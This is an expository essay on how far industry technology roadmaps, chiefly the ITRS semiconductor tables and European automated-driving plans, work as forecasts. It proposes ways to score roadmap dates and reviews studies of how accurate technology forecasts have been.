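# How reliable industry technology roadmaps are as forecasts of when capabilities arrive

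## What a technology roadmap is and how its dates are made

A technology roadmap is a published plan, agreed by many organisations, that ties technical milestones to years. Firms tend to write one when no single company can move alone. A chip maker cannot print finer circuits until other companies have developed the necessary machines, materials and measuring instruments, and those suppliers want to know years ahead what their customers will need. The best-known series covers semiconductors. American companies began it in 1992, and experts from Europe and East Asia joined in 1998. European carmakers, suppliers, research institutes and public authorities have since written similar plans for automated driving. How far a roadmap's dates are predictions depends on where they came from, though outsiders readily take them as such. For chips, a reader can trace the dates' origins almost number by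 number.

### Moore's law and the first chip roadmaps

Chip planners started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Their stated purpose throughout was "staying on Moore's law", but the interval has changed over time. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote in 1965 that the count was doubling every year, and in 1975 he expected it to slow to a doubling every two years, as Kyu recounts in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*. The planners of 1994 worked with a fourfold increase every three years, or a doubling every 18 months. The 2001 edition of the roadmap also gives 18 months, and the 2009 edition gives 24.

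*International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) is an insiders' account of the early editions. Both men worked at SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers and the US government, and Seidel led one of the 1992 working groups. The roadmap's immediate forerunner was a 1991 workshop for a federal advisory committee, where nearly 100 participants considered whether the country could have a 0.12-micrometre manufacturing process by 2000, earlier than forecast. They concluded that the industry could get roughly one generation ahead of the forecasts. Companies mostly accepted the engineering but doubted whether going faster would be profitable.

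The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, then took over the work, with Moore as chair of its technology committee. In November 1992 about 200 people met for three days in Irving, Texas. Eleven working groups, on subjects such as lithography (the printing of circuit patterns) and packaging, had already circulated and revised a draft. At the meeting, joint sessions alternated with group sessions until the participants agreed or ran out of time, and remaining disputes went to an open debate. The resulting table showed feature size, the width of the smallest structures on the chip, shrinking from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.10 in 2007, with a new generation every three years. Spencer and Seidel note that these figures followed the historical trend and that the working groups started from them, so the trend line came before the engineering discussion.

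The 1994 edition shows more clearly how a trend becomes a date. Its planners assumed that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. Many experts objected that the pace would be exceedingly hard to keep, but Spencer and Seidel write that "no expectation or algorithm for slowing was agreed upon". The coordinators therefore kept the old rate, and the table's dates for 2007 and 2010 rest partly on that lack of agreement.

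These American editions of 1992, 1994 and 1997 make up the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS). In 1998 the industry associations of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined, and the series became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). It had a full edition in every odd year from 1999 to 2015 and corrected tables in the years between. Its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), began in May 2016, sponsored by IEEE, the engineers' professional association. The IRDS still appears, and IEEE's *IRDS™ Roadmap* page lists an update for 2025.

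### How the ITRS filled its tables

The 2001 edition had 839 expert volunteers, according to the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001). Of these, 324 came from the United States, 222 from Japan, 161 from Taiwan, 68 from Europe and 64 from Korea. A little over half worked for chip makers. Most of the rest came in roughly equal numbers from equipment and materials suppliers and from universities, institutes and consortia. Twelve working groups each wrote a chapter, and their delegates met three times that year, in Grenoble, San Francisco and Santa Clara.

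A small international committee drew up the headline tables, which set a handful of key dimensions for each year, before the working groups began their chapters. The committee based the figures partly on the economic case for keeping up the historical rate of progress. It said openly that they were a "top-down business incentive" to counter the working groups' tendency to become conservative about their own fields. Each group could tie rows in its own tables to a headline row. If the committee later pulled that headline row forward by a year, the dependent rows moved with it by default, before anyone had re-examined the physics.

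The most important headline row was the half-pitch of DRAM, a computer's main working memory. Half-pitch is half the distance from one line of wiring to the next, and the ITRS used it to define the process node, a generation of chip manufacturing. Each new node shrank the half-pitch to about 0.7 times its previous value. Because 0.7 squared is about one half, twice as many components then fit in the same area. The committee started from 350 nanometres in 1995 (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and halved the figure every second node, which gives the sequence 350, 247.5, 175, 123.7, 87.5, 61.9, 43.8, 30.9 and 21.9.

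In order, these round to the familiar 350, 250, 180, 130, 90, 65, 45, 32 and 22 nanometres. To date the nodes, the committee also had to choose the time between them. The industry had taken two years per node since 1995. The committee settled on three from 2001 onwards, which slows the yearly shrinkage from about 16% to about 11%, and said it would revisit the question in 2002. The 22-nanometre node is five steps after the 130-nanometre node of 2001, so choosing three years instead of two moved its projected date from 2011 to 2016.

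The committee calculated other rows of the 2001 table from its assumptions. The area of a memory cell, the structure that stores one bit, is a design factor times the square of the half-pitch. The committee assumed that by 2013 the half-pitch would be 32 nanometres and the design factor would have fallen from 8 to 4. The table therefore lists a cell area of 0.0041 square micrometres for 2013, which is 4 times 0.032 squared.

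Node names no longer correspond to any such measurement. By 2009 the committee had dropped the term from its tables because memory chips and processors were shrinking at different rates and companies were using "node" in press releases without saying what it measured. Manufacturers kept the word as a label. For example, Semiconductor Digest, a trade magazine, describes a "2nm" production platform from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and experimental Intel transistors whose 6-nanometre gates count as extremely short.

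The year at the top of a column also has an exact meaning. A capability can arrive as a demonstration, a first sale, volume production or wide use, and these may be years apart. In 2001 the ITRS counted a technology as arrived when a plant with production equipment first shipped more than 10,000 chips a month and a second company followed within three months. By 2009 the committee had dropped the monthly volume and relied on qualification, meaning that the process had passed its tests and customers had approved the product for shipment. Under either rule, the date applies to the leading manufacturers, and many others adopt the technology much later or never.

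### The red cells

Each number in the technical tables also had a colour. White meant that a manufacturing method existed and engineers were refining it. Yellow meant that they knew of a method but had not fully developed it. Red meant that nobody knew of one. Later editions added a marker for stopgaps good enough to let production start on time. People in the industry called a block of red cells the "Red Brick Wall".

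Kyu quotes a metaphor from the 1994 edition that explains the scheme, in which paved roads of proven technology give way to unimproved roads and footpaths, and then to trails that nobody has blazed yet. The first two of the five generations in a 15-year table were supposed to rely on proven technology. By 2001 that portion had become short. According to the foreword to that year's ITRS, the red entries, which mark targets with no known method of manufacture, began within five years in most areas and so filled roughly the last ten years of a typical table. The memory cell was among the better cases, since by Kyu's reading its red entries began only in 2013, with the figure of 0.0041.

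According to the committee, a red number could mean either of two things. The experts might agree that the industry would reach the value eventually, "perhaps late", but not trust any proposed way of doing so. Or they might agree that the industry would never reach it, because progress would stop or some other solution would make the value irrelevant. Both cases have the same colour in the table, so a reader who quotes a red number and its year from an ITRS table as the industry's expectation may be quoting something that the industry's experts had agreed would not happen. The committee warned in 2001, and again in 2009, that assuming every number would be implemented, whatever its colour, "would be a serious mistake".

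New editions changed the numbers as well. Spencer and Seidel, who put the cost of the process at about $1 million a year, conceded of roadmaps in general that "as soon as they are written, they are out of date". Kyu collected the successive figures for the memory cell, and the column for 2013 looks like this:

| Edition | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 | 2011 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
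| Cell area given for 2013 (µm²) | 0.0041 | 0.0061 | 0.0061 | 0.0061 | 0.0038 | 0.0031 | 0.0047 |

A smaller cell is harder to make, so the planners were easing the requirement when they raised the cell size in 2003 and 2013, and tightening it when they lowered the size in 2009 and 2011. The 2003 figure matches the formula with a design factor of 6 instead of 4, which suggests that the planners had stopped counting on the cleverer cell layout by that date. The ITRS editions give seven predictions for 2013, the first made twelve years ahead and the last in 2013 itself, so any claim that the roadmap was right or wrong has to name the edition.

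### The European roadmaps for automated driving

European plans for automated driving use the levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 0 the human drives, though the car may give warnings. At level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver keeps watching the road. At level 3 the driver may do something else but must take over within seconds when the car signals. A level 4 car never needs a human to take over as long as it stays within set conditions, such as a motorway or a mapped part of a city, and a level 5 car can drive itself anywhere.

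ERTRAC, the European Road Transport Research Advisory Council, brings together industry, research organisations and public authorities. It set up a task force in 2014, and more than 80 experts worked on the roadmap for a year, according to the notice headed ERTRAC's *final Automated Driving roadmap published* (2015). The charts in ERTRAC's *Automated Driving Roadmap* (2015) place functions such as a "highway pilot" by SAE level and by year, from 2015 to 2030. Separate charts run to 2025 and show the research, trials, regulation and industrial development that would have to come first. The task force later became a permanent working group, which issued further editions in 2019 and 2022. Its leaders come from BMW, Volvo Group, Bosch and the Austrian motorway operator ASFINAG, according to ERTRAC's *Connectivity and Automated Driving* page.

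In the same year, Dokic, Müller and Meyer (2015) published *European Roadmap Smart Systems for Automated Driving* for EPoSS, an industry platform for sensors and other electronic systems. They drew on surveys and consultations among major European car manufacturers and suppliers, followed by meetings and workshops. The roadmap's three milestones are level 3 in slow and simple traffic in 2020, level 4 on motorways by 2025 and level 4 in cities by 2030.

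These two judgements are not independent. Dokic and colleagues offered their work as a contribution to a broader ERTRAC strategy. The ERTRAC task force based its own roadmap on existing documents and named EPoSS among the bodies whose work it did not want to duplicate. Dokic and colleagues also drew on older announcements, citing a 2012 prediction by European suppliers that highly automated driving would be possible from 2020 and full automation from 2025. Their source is a press release from Continental, a large parts maker. When several roadmaps give similar years, some of the agreement may come from copying.

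The driving roadmaps also used less arithmetic than the ITRS and had no equivalent of its 0.7 rule. Their dates came from what firms thought feasible and how long trials and changes in the law might take. ERTRAC's roadmap also proposed four research topics for public funding under the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, three of them with suggested budgets ranging from €15 million to €30 million. Such grants usually go to companies and institutes like those on the task force. The people who drew the timeline therefore had an interest in it looking both urgent and achievable, though this does not make the dates wrong.

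### Trend, requirement, target or forecast

A date in a roadmap can be an extrapolated trend, a requirement, a target or a forecast. An extrapolated trend shows where a past rate of change leads if it continues. A requirement is what has to be ready by a certain year for something else to work. A target is a date or value that the authors want to reach and plan for, whether or not they think it likely. A forecast is what they expect to happen, ideally with a probability. Only a forecast can be wrong in the ordinary sense if nothing arrives by the date, because a missed target may just have been ambitious and a requirement can be correct but unmet.

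The 2013 figure of 0.0041 square micrometres for a memory cell fits all four descriptions. It was a trend because it came from a formula. It was also a requirement, since the 2001 ITRS presents its tables as showing which capabilities the industry needs to stay on Moore's law. The same pages refer to "targets" for research to meet. They also describe the tables as "current best estimates" of when technologies will enter production, and the foreword opens by stating that the volume "predicts the main trends" of the next 15 years. Yet the figure was marked red, meaning that the experts had no method they were confident in and perhaps did not expect ever to find one.

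Eight years later the committee was more guarded but still inconsistent. The cover of the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition Executive Summary* (2009) carries a disclaimer that the roadmap is "intended for technology assessment only", and the same words appear on the ITRS's *More Moore* (2015), a chapter of the last edition. In the 2009 summary, the committee called the ITRS "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should go, denied that any company had committed itself to the dates, and ruled out using them in legal disputes. But a few pages later, it wrote that the ITRS "focuses on forecasting the earliest introduction" of leading technologies.

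The driving roadmaps also mix forecasts, targets and requirements. Dokic and colleagues set out both to forecast ("to predict the scope" of future developments) and to list requirements, stating which research must happen when if the milestones are to be met. They say motorway automation will come in "2025 at the latest", but elsewhere they call the lack of a suitable legal framework one of the greatest roadblocks. The dates therefore seem to depend on the law changing in time, though the milestones do not include that condition. ERTRAC's task force was more open about its uncertainty, leaving any estimate of the likelihood of its deployment paths to later versions and giving "only a rough time estimation" for level 5. An ERTRAC (2024) presentation still describes the roadmap's use cases as "ambitious and realistic", that is, as both targets and forecasts.

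A Delphi survey, by contrast, is designed for forecasting. An organiser puts the same questions to a panel of experts in several rounds, shows them the group's answers after each round, usually without names, and lets them revise their own. The result is a spread of dates, and its width shows how far the experts disagree. A roadmap's consensus table has only one value per cell, so readers can't see any disagreement there was in the meeting.

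In the chip roadmap, colours convey a little of the uncertainty that single values leave out. The 2009 ITRS says it is reasonable to treat the numbers as guidelines for forecasting where manufacturers know a solution or an acceptable workaround, but that red numbers are warnings and should not even be read as targets. The 2015 ERTRAC roadmap also uses colour in its charts, with blue for industrial development, green for regulation, pink for trials and yellow for research. These colours don't show how sure the experts were of the year.

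## How to score a roadmap, and how technology forecasts do in general

Roadmaps mix forecasts with targets and requirements, so when a technology misses its date, the roadmap's writers can always say they never meant the date as a prediction. Scoring still treats every date as a forecast, because the score measures how well a reader would have done by believing the document. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (US National Academies, 2010) says that accuracy is desirable but not strictly necessary for a forecast to succeed. That view is reasonable for a research manager deciding which projects to start, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know when a technology will arrive.

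### Five measures

Slip is the actual year of arrival minus the predicted year, so it is positive when a technology comes late and negative when it comes early. An error of two years matters little for a date set 15 years ahead and a lot for one set three years ahead. Relative slip therefore divides the slip by the lead time, which is the number of years between publication and the predicted year:

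relative slip = (actual year − predicted year) ÷ (predicted year − publication year)

A relative slip of 0.5 means that the wait was 50% longer than predicted. A milestone that is still ahead on the day of publication cannot score below −1, because it cannot arrive before that day, but there is no upper limit, and a late one can score 3 or 10. Japan's Delphi surveys of future technology, run about every five years since 1971, include an example of the lowest score. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, recalls that experts in the sixth survey expected scientists to clone livestock from body cells in 2015. They answered just before the announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997. The slip was −18 years, and the relative slip, counted from 1997, was −1.

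A third measure is the share of milestones due so far that were met on time. It is easy to understand, but a miss of one month counts the same as a miss of 20 years. A fourth measure is whether the milestones arrived in the predicted order. A roadmap can have every date wrong and still get the order right, which is useful to anyone planning one step after another. This measure counts the pairs of milestones with different dates in which the one predicted first also came first.

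Drift, the fifth measure, is the change in a milestone's predicted year divided by the number of years between editions. A drift of 0 means the date held, and a drift of 1 means the milestone is still as many years away as it was in the earlier edition. Readers can use drift as a warning long before anyone knows the outcome. In the fifth Japanese survey, of 1992, the experts expected treatments that stop cancer from spreading to be in practical use by 2007. In the ninth, about 18 years later, they expected a drug of this kind by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032. Comparing 2007 with 2023 gives a drift of about 0.9, and comparing it with 2032 gives about 1.4.

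Chip roadmaps need one more step because they predict a value for a given year. To find the delay, the scorer can look up when the industry reached that value, or divide the shortfall by the rate of progress. In 2001 the ITRS assumed that half-pitch would shrink by about 11% a year. At that pace, if a roadmap predicted 32 nanometres for a given year and the industry had only reached 36, the industry would be about one year behind.

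### A worked example

Suppose that a roadmap published in 2015 contained three items, and that someone scores it in 2026.

| Item | Due | Met | Slip (years) | Relative slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2020 | 2022 | 2 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| B | 2022 | not yet | at least 4 | at least 4/7, about 0.57 |
| C | 2025 | 2021 | −4 | −4/10 = −0.4 |

If item B is left out because it has no year of arrival, the average relative slip is exactly zero, even though the roadmap got no date right, because the errors for A and C cancel out. Including B at its minimum slip raises the average to at least 0.19. If the signs are ignored, the average error is at least 0.46 of the lead time. The median is 0.4 and will stay there whatever happens to B, since B already has the largest slip of the three. That makes the median a safer summary than the average when some items are still open. Only one of the three items arrived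 by its date. The roadmap also predicted the order poorly, with only one of the three pairs (A before B) correct.

The result also depends on what "met" means. If item A's maker demonstrated it in 2019, it first went on sale in 2022, and it is still not in wide use in 2026, the relative slip is −0.2 for the demonstration, 0.4 for the first sale and at least 1.2 for wide use. All three scores are correct, but they range from slightly early to very late. Where a roadmap doesn't define arrival, the scorer should give the result under more than one definition.

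### Milestones that have not arrived

Statisticians call an observation like item B censored. For example, if a patient is still alive when a medical trial ends, researchers know only that the patient survived at least as long as the trial lasted. Dropping such patients would make the disease look deadlier than it is, and dropping unmet milestones similarly makes a roadmap look less over-optimistic than it was, because the latest items are the ones most likely to be missing. The right entry for an unmet milestone is "at least this late", with a minimum delay that grows each year until the milestone is met.

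The bound holds even if the milestone never arrives. Yokoo reports that assessors blamed a rival technology for about 30% of the unrealized topics in the fourth and fifth Japanese surveys. One was a worldwide ISDN network, a digital telephone system that experts had expected by 2004. A scorer should count it as unmet but note the reason, because a reader who only wanted the service may have got it another way.

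Items that are not yet due can bias the score in the opposite direction. If the invented roadmap also had items due in 2030, only those that came early would have an arrival year by 2026. Counting only these would make the forecasts look too cautious. The scorer can either exclude every item due after 2026, including the early arrivals, or also count the items that have not arrived, recording their slip for now as at least −4 years.

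### The extrapolation baseline

A roadmap may score well only because its subject is easy to predict. One can test this by extending the past trend, which takes no expertise, and checking whether those dates or the roadmap's were closer to the actual dates.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer such a baseline and measure its errors. They collected cost records for 53 technologies, went back to earlier points in each record, forecast the later costs from the data available at that point, and compared the forecasts with what followed. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock:

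y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (negative if the technology is getting cheaper) and n(t) is that year's shock. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest log cost plus τ times the average past change. In this model, each shock permanently shifts the cost in later years, so errors accumulate.

If the shocks are independent with standard deviation K, and the forecaster estimates μ from m past yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is K²(τ + τ²/m). The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from the error in the estimated rate, which adds to the forecast error every year. With five past changes, the typical error is 1.1K one year ahead, 3.2K five years ahead and 5.5K ten years ahead. The model fit the actual errors well once Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over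 into the next year.

The method gives probabilities, unlike a roadmap table. The cost of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. They contrast the method with expert opinion, which can be biased by shared information, herding or vested interests. For several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were about a third of the actual cost. Farmer and Lafond still recommend using expert forecasts alongside the method.

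A more elaborate baseline would probably change little. Wright's law, the main alternative, ties cost to the total number of units produced so far instead of to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared its forecasts with forecasts based on time and found that the two nearly always erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Chip roadmaps are harder to test this way because the planners took their dates from the trend. A roadmap that copies the trend can only tie with it, so the test is informative only where the planners departed from the trend, as in the 2001 switch from two to three years per node. Even there, the baseline depends on how far back the scorer looks, because three years had been the historical pace when the series began. The scorer should choose the period before looking at the outcome.

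Extrapolation also needs a quantity with a measured history. A milestone such as level 4 driving on motorways has no such history, because a car either can or cannot do it. The fallback is to take a base rate from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. Several teams have scored large collections of old technology forecasts that could serve as this reference class.

### How the large studies keep score

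The strictest of these studies score forecasts on the date itself. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used about 300 forecasts that a consultancy had analysed for the US Defense Department. They counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the lead time of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event falls between 1997 and 2003. This means the relative slip, as defined above, must lie between −0.3 and 0.3. All three items in the invented roadmap fail this test, including the one that arrived early.

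*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study commissioned by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used the same rule. Mullins, who had also worked on the earlier study, took 761 assessable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. All were for at least ten years ahead, and many concerned population or the economy rather than technology. The team could check only 435 of them and excluded 12 outliers from the statistics.

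Other studies score only whether the technology existed by the end of the forecast period. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank book and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded each statement from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A technology got full marks if someone in any country had, by 2020, built and qualified a working system, offered one for sale or put one into service, even experimentally. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports how a panel judged 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000.

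Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy has by far the largest collection of forecasts. Its first five surveys, from 1971 to 1992, covered between 644 and 1,149 topics each. During the ninth survey, twelve expert panels sorted topics from earlier surveys into fully realised, partially realised and not realised. They did not compare predicted with actual years because, according to Yokoo, the exact year is often hard to determine, so the results do not directly measure slip.

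| Study | Forecasts | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | about 300, on technology | within 30% of lead time | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 128 on technology, at least 10 years ahead | within 30% of lead time | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, on military technology in 2020 | exists by 2020, partial credit | 0.76 on average |
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | panel finds it good and timely | under 50% |
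| Yokoo | topics of five Delphi surveys | at least partially realised by the ninth survey | about 70% |

Kott and Perconti describe their score of 0.76 as far higher than the 14% of Fye and colleagues, but differences in scoring rules account for an unknown part of that gap. A technology that arrived 15 years early counts as a success in the military study but as a failure under the 30% rule. Kott and Perconti also turned cautious statements ("possible, if research succeeds") into flat predictions, which tends to lower the forecasters' scores. The Army scientists graded the forecasts two years before 2020.

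In the Japanese data, the definition of arrival can reverse a ranking. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) compared the surveys 20 years after each was conducted. By then, 28% of the first survey's topics had fully come about, compared with 10% of the fifth's. If partial realisation counts, the fifth survey is ahead, with 68% to the first's 64%. The questions had also become harder, with topics that the experts expected soon falling from 24% of the first survey to 2% of the fifth. Topics about wide use became more common too, and assessors often mark these as partially realised because wide use is difficult to judge. The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) covers 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys and again finds that about 70% have come about at least in part.

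### Horizon, method and type of technology

Fye and colleagues found that longer forecasts were less accurate, as one would expect. Of the nine attributes they examined, only lead time and method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Yokoo also reports that topics expected early came about more often. In Mullins's data, however, the success rate hardly varied with lead time, at 34% for ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond 20. Fye and Mullins both allowed an error of 30% of the lead time, which favours long forecasts because it gives a ten-year forecast three years of leeway and a 30-year forecast nine. But because both studies used this rule, it can't explain why their results differ. A likelier reason is that Mullins included population forecasts, which concern slow-moving quantities and had the highest success rate of any subject. For technology alone, the evidence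 favours a decline in accuracy as lead time grows.

Mullins found that forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 49% of the time, those from qualitative trends 42%, models 38%, scenarios 31% and expert opinion 17%. A date picked at random would have succeeded 21% of the time. Trends, models and scenarios scored well above that rate, but expert opinion scored below it. The test doesn't support Mullins's conclusion that every method beats a guess. Mullins tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and took the failure to find that as proof that it was better.

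This poor result for experts rests on narrow evidence, since nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study, an early Delphi exercise. The forecasts from quantitative trends came from three documents, with success rates of 68% for one on space technology, 43% for one on city populations and 20% for one on agriculture. Success rates therefore varied more among documents that used the same method than between methods, and the effects of subject and method are hard to separate. Mullins also cites older research that is more relevant to roadmap committees. Armstrong found that experts who forecast jointly were much less accurate than the average of separate expert opinions, and Carbone and colleagues found that quantitative forecasts got worse when experts revised them.

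Mullins found that long-range forecasts are equally likely to be too early and too late, but this finding has the same flaw as the invented roadmap without item B. Mullins could calculate slip only for events that had happened, which were 236 of the 423. Of the 58 expert forecasts, 39 had passed their dates with no event. If these count as late, the median expert date was too early. The other 19 alone make the experts look too cautious, because those events came about six years sooner than predicted on average.

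None of these studies counts the important technologies that nobody predicted, and Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious gap in their own work. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reports that a search for systematic evaluations of this kind found only a few, all with many limitations. The percentages are so far only weak base rates for any particular roadmap.

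The studies agree most that forecasts are more accurate for computing and communications than for other technologies. Kott and Perconti report an average score of 0.87 for sensing, communications, electronic warfare and command systems, against 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. They also report that about 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communications were correct, against less than about 50% in every other field. In Japan, the share of topics that were fully realised was high in information and communication technology and low in transport and energy. Albright suggests that computing's rising performance and falling cost were already visible as trends in 1967 and made accurate long-range forecasts possible. Chip planners worked with the same trends, so their subject was easier to forecast than driving. A better score for a chip roadmap than for a driving roadmap would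 therefore not by itself mean that the chip planners were better forecasters.

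## Chips: the forecasts of feature size, memory and transistor dimensions

The first American roadmap, of November 1992, makes a good test case because all its dates have passed and its main table is short enough to check in full. Spencer and Seidel reproduce the table. Apart from wafer diameter, it gives these figures for each year:

| Year | Feature size (µm) | DRAM bits per chip | DRAM chip area (mm²) | SRAM bits per chip | Logic gates per chip | Logic chip area (mm²) | Wafer processing cost ($/cm²) |
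|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.5 | 16 Mb | 132 | 4 Mb | 300,000 | 250 | 4.00 |
| 1995 | 0.35 | 64 Mb | 200 | 16 Mb | 800,000 | 400 | 3.90 |
| 1998 | 0.25 | 256 Mb | 320 | 64 Mb | 2 million | 600 | 3.80 |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 1 Gb | 500 | 256 Mb | 5 million | 800 | 3.70 |
| 2004 | 0.12 | 4 Gb | 700 | 1 Gb | 10 million | 1,000 | 3.60 |
| 2007 | 0.10 | 16 Gb | 1,000 | 4 Gb | 20 million | 1,250 | 3.50 |

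Mb and Gb stand for megabits and gigabits. SRAM is a kind of memory that is faster than DRAM but takes more room per bit. The 1992 figures describe chips of that year, so each quantity has five forecasts. The years mark the start of production, but Spencer and Seidel concede that some entries describe a mature generation instead, so a one-year slip means little.

### Feature size came early

DRAM half-pitch is the best measure of feature size, because later editions plotted it on the same line as the feature sizes in the older roadmaps. The 2009 ITRS gives production years for half-pitch back to 1995. These years are approximate, because the committee calculated them from a trend it had matched to surveys of memory makers.

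| Feature size (µm) | Predicted | In production | Slip (years) | Relative slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1995 | 1995 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1998 | 1998 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 2001 | 2000 | −1 | −0.11 |
| 0.12 | 2004 | about 2003 | −1 | −0.09 |
| 0.10 | 2007 | 2004 | −3 | −0.20 |

The date for 0.12 micrometres comes from the committee's formula, in which half-pitch halves every five years from 180 nanometres in 2000. No size arrived later than forecast, so any error was on the side of caution. All five forecasts also pass the 30% test that Fye and colleagues used, which is a very good result for a table that reached 15 years ahead.

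The table's forecasts look even more cautious when counted in other ways. At the time, the ITRS dated the 180-nanometre node to 1999, not 2000, and the 130-nanometre node to 2001, not mid-2002. By those earlier dates, 0.18 micrometres arrived two years ahead of the table's forecast. The dates may differ partly because, from 2003, the committee explicitly required that customers had qualified the product. The gap also grows if "feature size" means the transistor's gate, the electrode that switches the current on and off. The 1999 ITRS forecast microprocessor gates of 100 nanometres in 2001, six years before the 1992 table's date for 0.10 micrometres.

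Ordinary production lagged behind the leading manufacturers' dates. In a passage from 1995, Spencer and Seidel wrote that the 16-megabit chips of the day were made with 0.5-micrometre technology. They expected the factories then under construction to reach 0.35 and 0.25 micrometres "before the end of the decade".

The table produced a year earlier by the 1991 workshop on getting ahead of the forecasts erred in the opposite direction. It gave 0.35 micrometres in 1993, 0.25 in 1996, 0.18 in 1998 and 0.12 in 2000. These dates were two to three years too early against the same production years, though the comparison is a little harsh because the workshop aimed at engineering samples and early production. Still, industry experts produced both tables within 20 months of each other, and the industry's actual pace fell between them. The workshop had asked what was feasible with extra effort, while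 the 1992 planners, whose dates were slightly too late, had extended the historical trend.

### Memory per chip came late

The forecasts of DRAM capacity did much worse. Spencer and Seidel's 1995 passage mentions production of 4- and 16-megabit chips, when the forecast was 64 megabits. The ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2000), an update of the headline tables, lists 256 megabits as the generation in production in 1999. Ten years later, DRAM was "still at 2 Gbit", according to the 2009 ITRS.

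| Bits per chip | Predicted | In production | Slip (years) | Relative slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 Mb | 1995 | between 1996 and 1999 | 1 to 4 | 0.3 to 1.3 |
| 256 Mb | 1998 | 1999 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 1 Gb | 2001 | about 2006 | about 5 | about 0.5 |
| 4 Gb | 2004 | not by 2009 | at least 5 | at least 0.4 |
| 16 Gb | 2007 | not by 2009 | at least 2 | at least 0.1 |

The date for 1 gigabit assumes steady growth between 1999 and 2009. For 16 gigabits, the minimum slip of two years is certainly too low. The 2009 ITRS projected that capacity would double every three years and reach 64 gigabits in 2023, which implies 16 gigabits in 2017. If that projection held, the slip was ten years and the relative slip was 0.67.

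The result depends on whether flash memory, which keeps its data without power, counts as well as DRAM. The 1994 roadmap kept the 1992 capacities and dates but labelled the row "DRAM/Flash". By 2009, flash capacity had grown much faster than DRAM capacity. The ITRS gives 11 gigabits for a flash chip of that year with one bit per cell, and 22 gigabits with two. If two-bit flash counts, the forecast 16 gigabits arrived no more than two years late.

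### How one table erred in both directions

It seems odd that features shrank ahead of schedule while memory chips fell so far behind, since smaller features are what make room for more memory. But capacity also depends on how compactly engineers lay out each bit and on how large a chip they are willing to make. The number of bits per chip is the chip's area divided by the area each bit takes up. If that area is expressed in squares whose side is one feature size, the planned growth from 1992 to 2007 splits into three factors:

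1,024 ≈ 25 × 5.4 × 7.6

The 25 comes from smaller features, because going from 0.5 to 0.10 micrometres makes each square 25 times smaller. The 7.6 is the growth in chip area from 132 to 1,000 square millimetres. The remaining 5.4 has to come from layout. In the table's figures for 1992, each bit takes up about 31 squares, including its share of the circuitry around the memory cells, and by 2007 it takes up only about 6. The ITRS's figures for 2009 (a half-pitch of 52 nanometres and 2 gigabits on 61 square millimetres) allow the same calculation for what the industry did:

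| Source of growth | Planned, 1992–2007 | Achieved, 1992–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller features | × 25 | × 92 |
| More compact layout | × 5.4 | × 3.0 |
| Larger chips | × 7.6 | × 0.46 |
| Bits per chip | × 1,024 | × 128 |

The 1992 table implies a density of about 16 megabits per square millimetre in 2007. The industry had reached about 2 in 1999 and 34 in 2009, so at a steady rate of growth it passed 16 in 2006 or 2007. The density forecast was almost exactly right, though partly by luck, because the planners were too cautious about feature size and too optimistic about layout, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. The table required a tighter layout than any the ITRS expected even in 2009, when the committee planned to introduce a cell of four squares in 2011. With cells filling 56% of the chip, as the committee assumed, that design would still need about seven squares of chip area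 per bit.

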